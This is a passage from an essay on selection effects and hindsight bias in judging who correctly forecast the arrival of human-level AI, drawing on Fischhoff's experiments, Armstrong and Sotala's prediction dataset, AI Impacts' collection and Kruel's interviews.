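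Even a modest bias matters when someone's memory is the only evidence. The LessWrong participant who remembers thinking in 2016 that scaling had a 20 percent chance of producing AGI admits that he hadn't thought very explicitly about how much compute it would take. If his memory has shifted upward by nine points, roughly the effect in Fischhoff's second experiment, his estimate in 2016 was 11 percent. He may also have remembered correctly, but nobody can tell without a note from 2016. The community knows about the problem, since the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* retells the Gurkha experiment. But knowing about it may not help much, because Fischhoff's students did hardly any better when he told them to ignore the outcome.

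Hindsight is also unfair to people who were wrong. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, describes an Oregon prison warden who let a murderer out on an overnight pass. The man had been a model prisoner, but he escaped, and a newspaper then wrote that his record "as we read it now" showed he could not be trusted. In hindsight, Baidu's 2017 scaling curves also look like a clear sign of what was coming, but one LessWrong writer argues that an impartial observer at the time should have changed their mind only moderately. He says that even OpenAI expected more from trial-and-error learning than from text until its first GPT model showed promise.

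### Being right by luck

Suppose 100 people each name a year for the arrival of human-level AI, and their answers are spread evenly over fifty years, two to a year. If we count a forecast as right when it is within two years of the true date, five calendar years qualify. So

100 × 5 / 50 = 10

people will be right even if none of them knows anything about AI. (The number falls to six if AI arrives in the very first or last year.) *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018. Spread in the same way, 130 of them would be right by luck. The real predictions are less evenly spread, but there are enough of them that a few impressive successes need no explanation.

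A correct date is still some evidence of skill. Suppose five of the 100 people understand AI well enough to have a 60 percent chance of being right, while the other 95 are guessing and have a 10 percent chance. On average, three skilled people and 9.5 guessers will succeed. About 24 percent of the successful forecasters will therefore be skilled, compared with 5 percent of the whole group. If those forecasters then face an unrelated, equally hard question, about 65 percent of those who succeed again will be skilled. A second success is therefore strong further evidence of skill, provided it doesn't follow from the same assumption as the first.

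### Vague words and familiar dates

The dates people predict aren't evenly spread, and many people don't give a definite date. Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 concerned when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) converted each of these 95 to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint when a person gave a range, but when someone wrote "within thirty years", he had to decide from the context whether that was a range or a deadline.

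About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the cynical explanation that researchers choose such dates because they make their work look relevant but are too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

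Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and like 15 older predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake, because the spreadsheet column they had used to identify experts recorded how people justified their predictions. Grace (2016) reported this in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks had each been counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

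Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation. Dates 10 to 25 years away made up 54 percent of predictions by AGI researchers and 47 percent of those by futurists, but only 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. The preference for such dates was therefore real, but much stronger among people who focused on AGI.

The dates also depend on who interprets the words. Under Armstrong's rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can produce dates fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts applied a different rule to an edited version of the collection, recording the year by which each person seemed to think AI was more likely than not. This moved the median from 2030 to 2037 and the mean from 2046 to 2067.

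Yudkowsky's post about children living to see kindergarten shows how selective memory affects the current debate. During the 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs, one participant read the post as a median forecast that AI would kill everyone by late 2028. Yudkowsky replied that he had maintained that nobody knew the date. Because the post also says that AGI will take "surprisingly long", his supporters could quote it approvingly whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040.

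### Lists of failures

A list of someone's failures can be as selective as a list of their successes. Garfinkel admitted that his own examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes were cherry-picked. Failure lists are also biased towards forecasts that were too early, because we could see that "AI by 2000" was wrong in 2001, but "no AI before 2100" can't fail until AI arrives. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had named dates that passed without human-level AI. Anyone who judges a group by such a list will think its members expected AI sooner than they did.

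Selective memory may have contributed to the reputation of AI's early researchers for wild optimism. The six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection all gave unusually early dates for human-level AI. But a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists in it seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

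Supporters of the community have been equally selective in remembering what experts said. One of Yudkowsky's admirers recalled Kruel's interviews as funny to read. In this account, Schmidhuber was the only expert who thought AI might arrive in our lifetimes, and a dozen others said the date was unknowable or AGI was impossible. But eight interviewees, including Legg, gave median dates of 2032 or earlier, and Nilsson gave 2050. Kruel didn't ask Schmidhuber for a date. The same admirer first credited Legg's early forecast to Jan Leike, another AI researcher, and corrected the name after readers questioned it.

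Rumours can also add failed predictions to someone's record. A participant in the 2025 dispute had heard that Amodei once predicted AGI by 2024, but couldn't find a source and asked others for one. Critics shouldn't count the prediction against him unless someone finds a source.

### Forecasts that nobody published

Someone who attended the private talk in 2018 said its hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. The attendee gave no names or details. The story is believable, and secrecy made sense if publicity would have drawn more companies into a race. But we can't score the hosts' forecast without a milestone, a date and a probability. "Short" might have meant five years or twenty, and the hosts could have taken short timelines seriously while giving them only a 10 percent chance.

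Even with complete details of this one talk, we would also need to know what other people were predicting in private. Someone who privately expected AGI by 2022 has no reason to bring it up now. If ten advisers each favoured a different year and only those who turned out to be right mentioned it, the public would hear only about successes, however badly the group did.

The spreadsheet version of Tom Davidson's takeoff model is better evidence because it could show what the model predicted. Its date, December 2021, still comes from the memory of someone who worked on it, which outsiders have to trust.

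### Who counts as a member afterwards

The three ways of defining the community give it different records, and people can choose a definition after they know who was right. Amodei went to MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting as a critic of its choices, but supporters can now count his success with scaling as one of the community's. Matthews, by contrast, treats the Extropians as a separate group of futurists who went badly wrong. But Yudkowsky was active on their mailing list around 2000, and if he belongs to the community's history, it is hard to justify leaving out the people he was talking to there.

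Changes in membership can also distort a group's record. Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 10 make a correct forecast and 90 make a wrong one. Over the next ten years, half of those who were wrong lose interest and leave, while five outsiders who were right join. The group now has 60 members, of whom 15, or 25 percent, made a correct forecast, compared with 10 percent of the original group. A journalist who interviews the present members will get too favourable an impression, even if nobody lies.

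Selection also happens when people choose a career. A student who expects AGI in twenty years has more reason to work on it than one who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that even if people's forecasts are unbiased on average, a field that attracts only those with the earliest forecasts will predict AGI too early. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this effect amounts to decades. If AGI does arrive early, the same selection will make the field look good at forecasting.

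### Who gains from each story

The story that AI risk thinkers foresaw deep learning's progress helps charities that raise money for AI safety, foundations that must defend their past grants, and AI companies whose founders can present themselves as visionaries. Debunking that story helps companies that want less regulation, researchers who dismissed AGI, and charities that compete for the same donations. Both accounts also attract readers. These interests can distort the record even if everyone tells the truth, because people with a reason to tell a story will tell it more often.

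Yudkowsky complains that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. If he is right, writers had a financial reason to attack short timelines. But Yudkowsky has a stake in the dispute, since his institute sought money from the foundation and he blames the foundation's views for how it spent that money. Another participant in the debate defended the foundation by saying its advisers had made unusually large profits from betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. Investments are better evidence than memories when someone publishes all the trades, because otherwise we are likely to hear mainly about the profitable ones.

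Publicity also affects which forecasts enter the record, because people with something exciting to say are more likely to say it without being asked. AI Impacts compared people's voluntary public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though about half of them showed little difference. For example, participants at the AGI-09 conference gave a median of 2040, compared with 2033 in public statements by AGI researchers.

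### Counting all the forecasts

AI Impacts' collection allows a fairer count because its editors applied the same rules to everyone. They removed survey results, duplicates, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions. This left 65 entries. The table covers those made since 2000 that give a date by which AI would more likely than not exist.

| Group | Number of forecasts | Median date |
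|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The forecasts people celebrate are Moravec's and Legg's for 2028 and Kurzweil's for 2029. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, all three will look remarkably accurate compared with the overall median of 2042. But half of the AGI researchers in the table had named 2033 or earlier, so Legg's date was not unusual among people who shared his interest. The AGI researchers as a group will also deserve credit for forecasting better than other AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives in 2045 instead, the other AI researchers' median will be closer than the AGI researchers'.

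The collection doesn't record who was worried about AI, but Kruel's interviews give some idea. Thirteen people, including Legg, gave him a median year for human-level AI. If it arrives in 2030, five will have been right to within two years (Legg, Hall, Ozkural, Wang and Orseau), three will have been too early and five too late. Legg's is the forecast people remember, and he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Hall and Wang were just as close, but thought it unreasonable to demand proof that an AI would be friendly. Legg's example alone suggests that worried people foresaw the date, but all thirteen answers together suggest that people working on AGI did, whether or not they were worried.

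Timing would also explain part of their success. In AI Impacts' collection, people typically predicted that AI would arrive in about thirty years, and this changed little after 2000. If AI arrives in 2030, people who said "thirty years" around 2000 will look farsighted, even though people who said the same thing in 1970 were wrong.

These distortions are much smaller in tournaments. For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute fixed the questions in advance, kept everyone's answers, and published the results for whole groups. Participants can't make their forecasts look better by misremembering them, and nobody can leave out the people who did badly. The choice of questions still matters, as does the fact that many experts dropped out. People can also quote the results selectively, for example by citing the experts' better forecasts on mathematics and ignoring their worse ones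 on hydrogen prices, but anyone can look up the rest.
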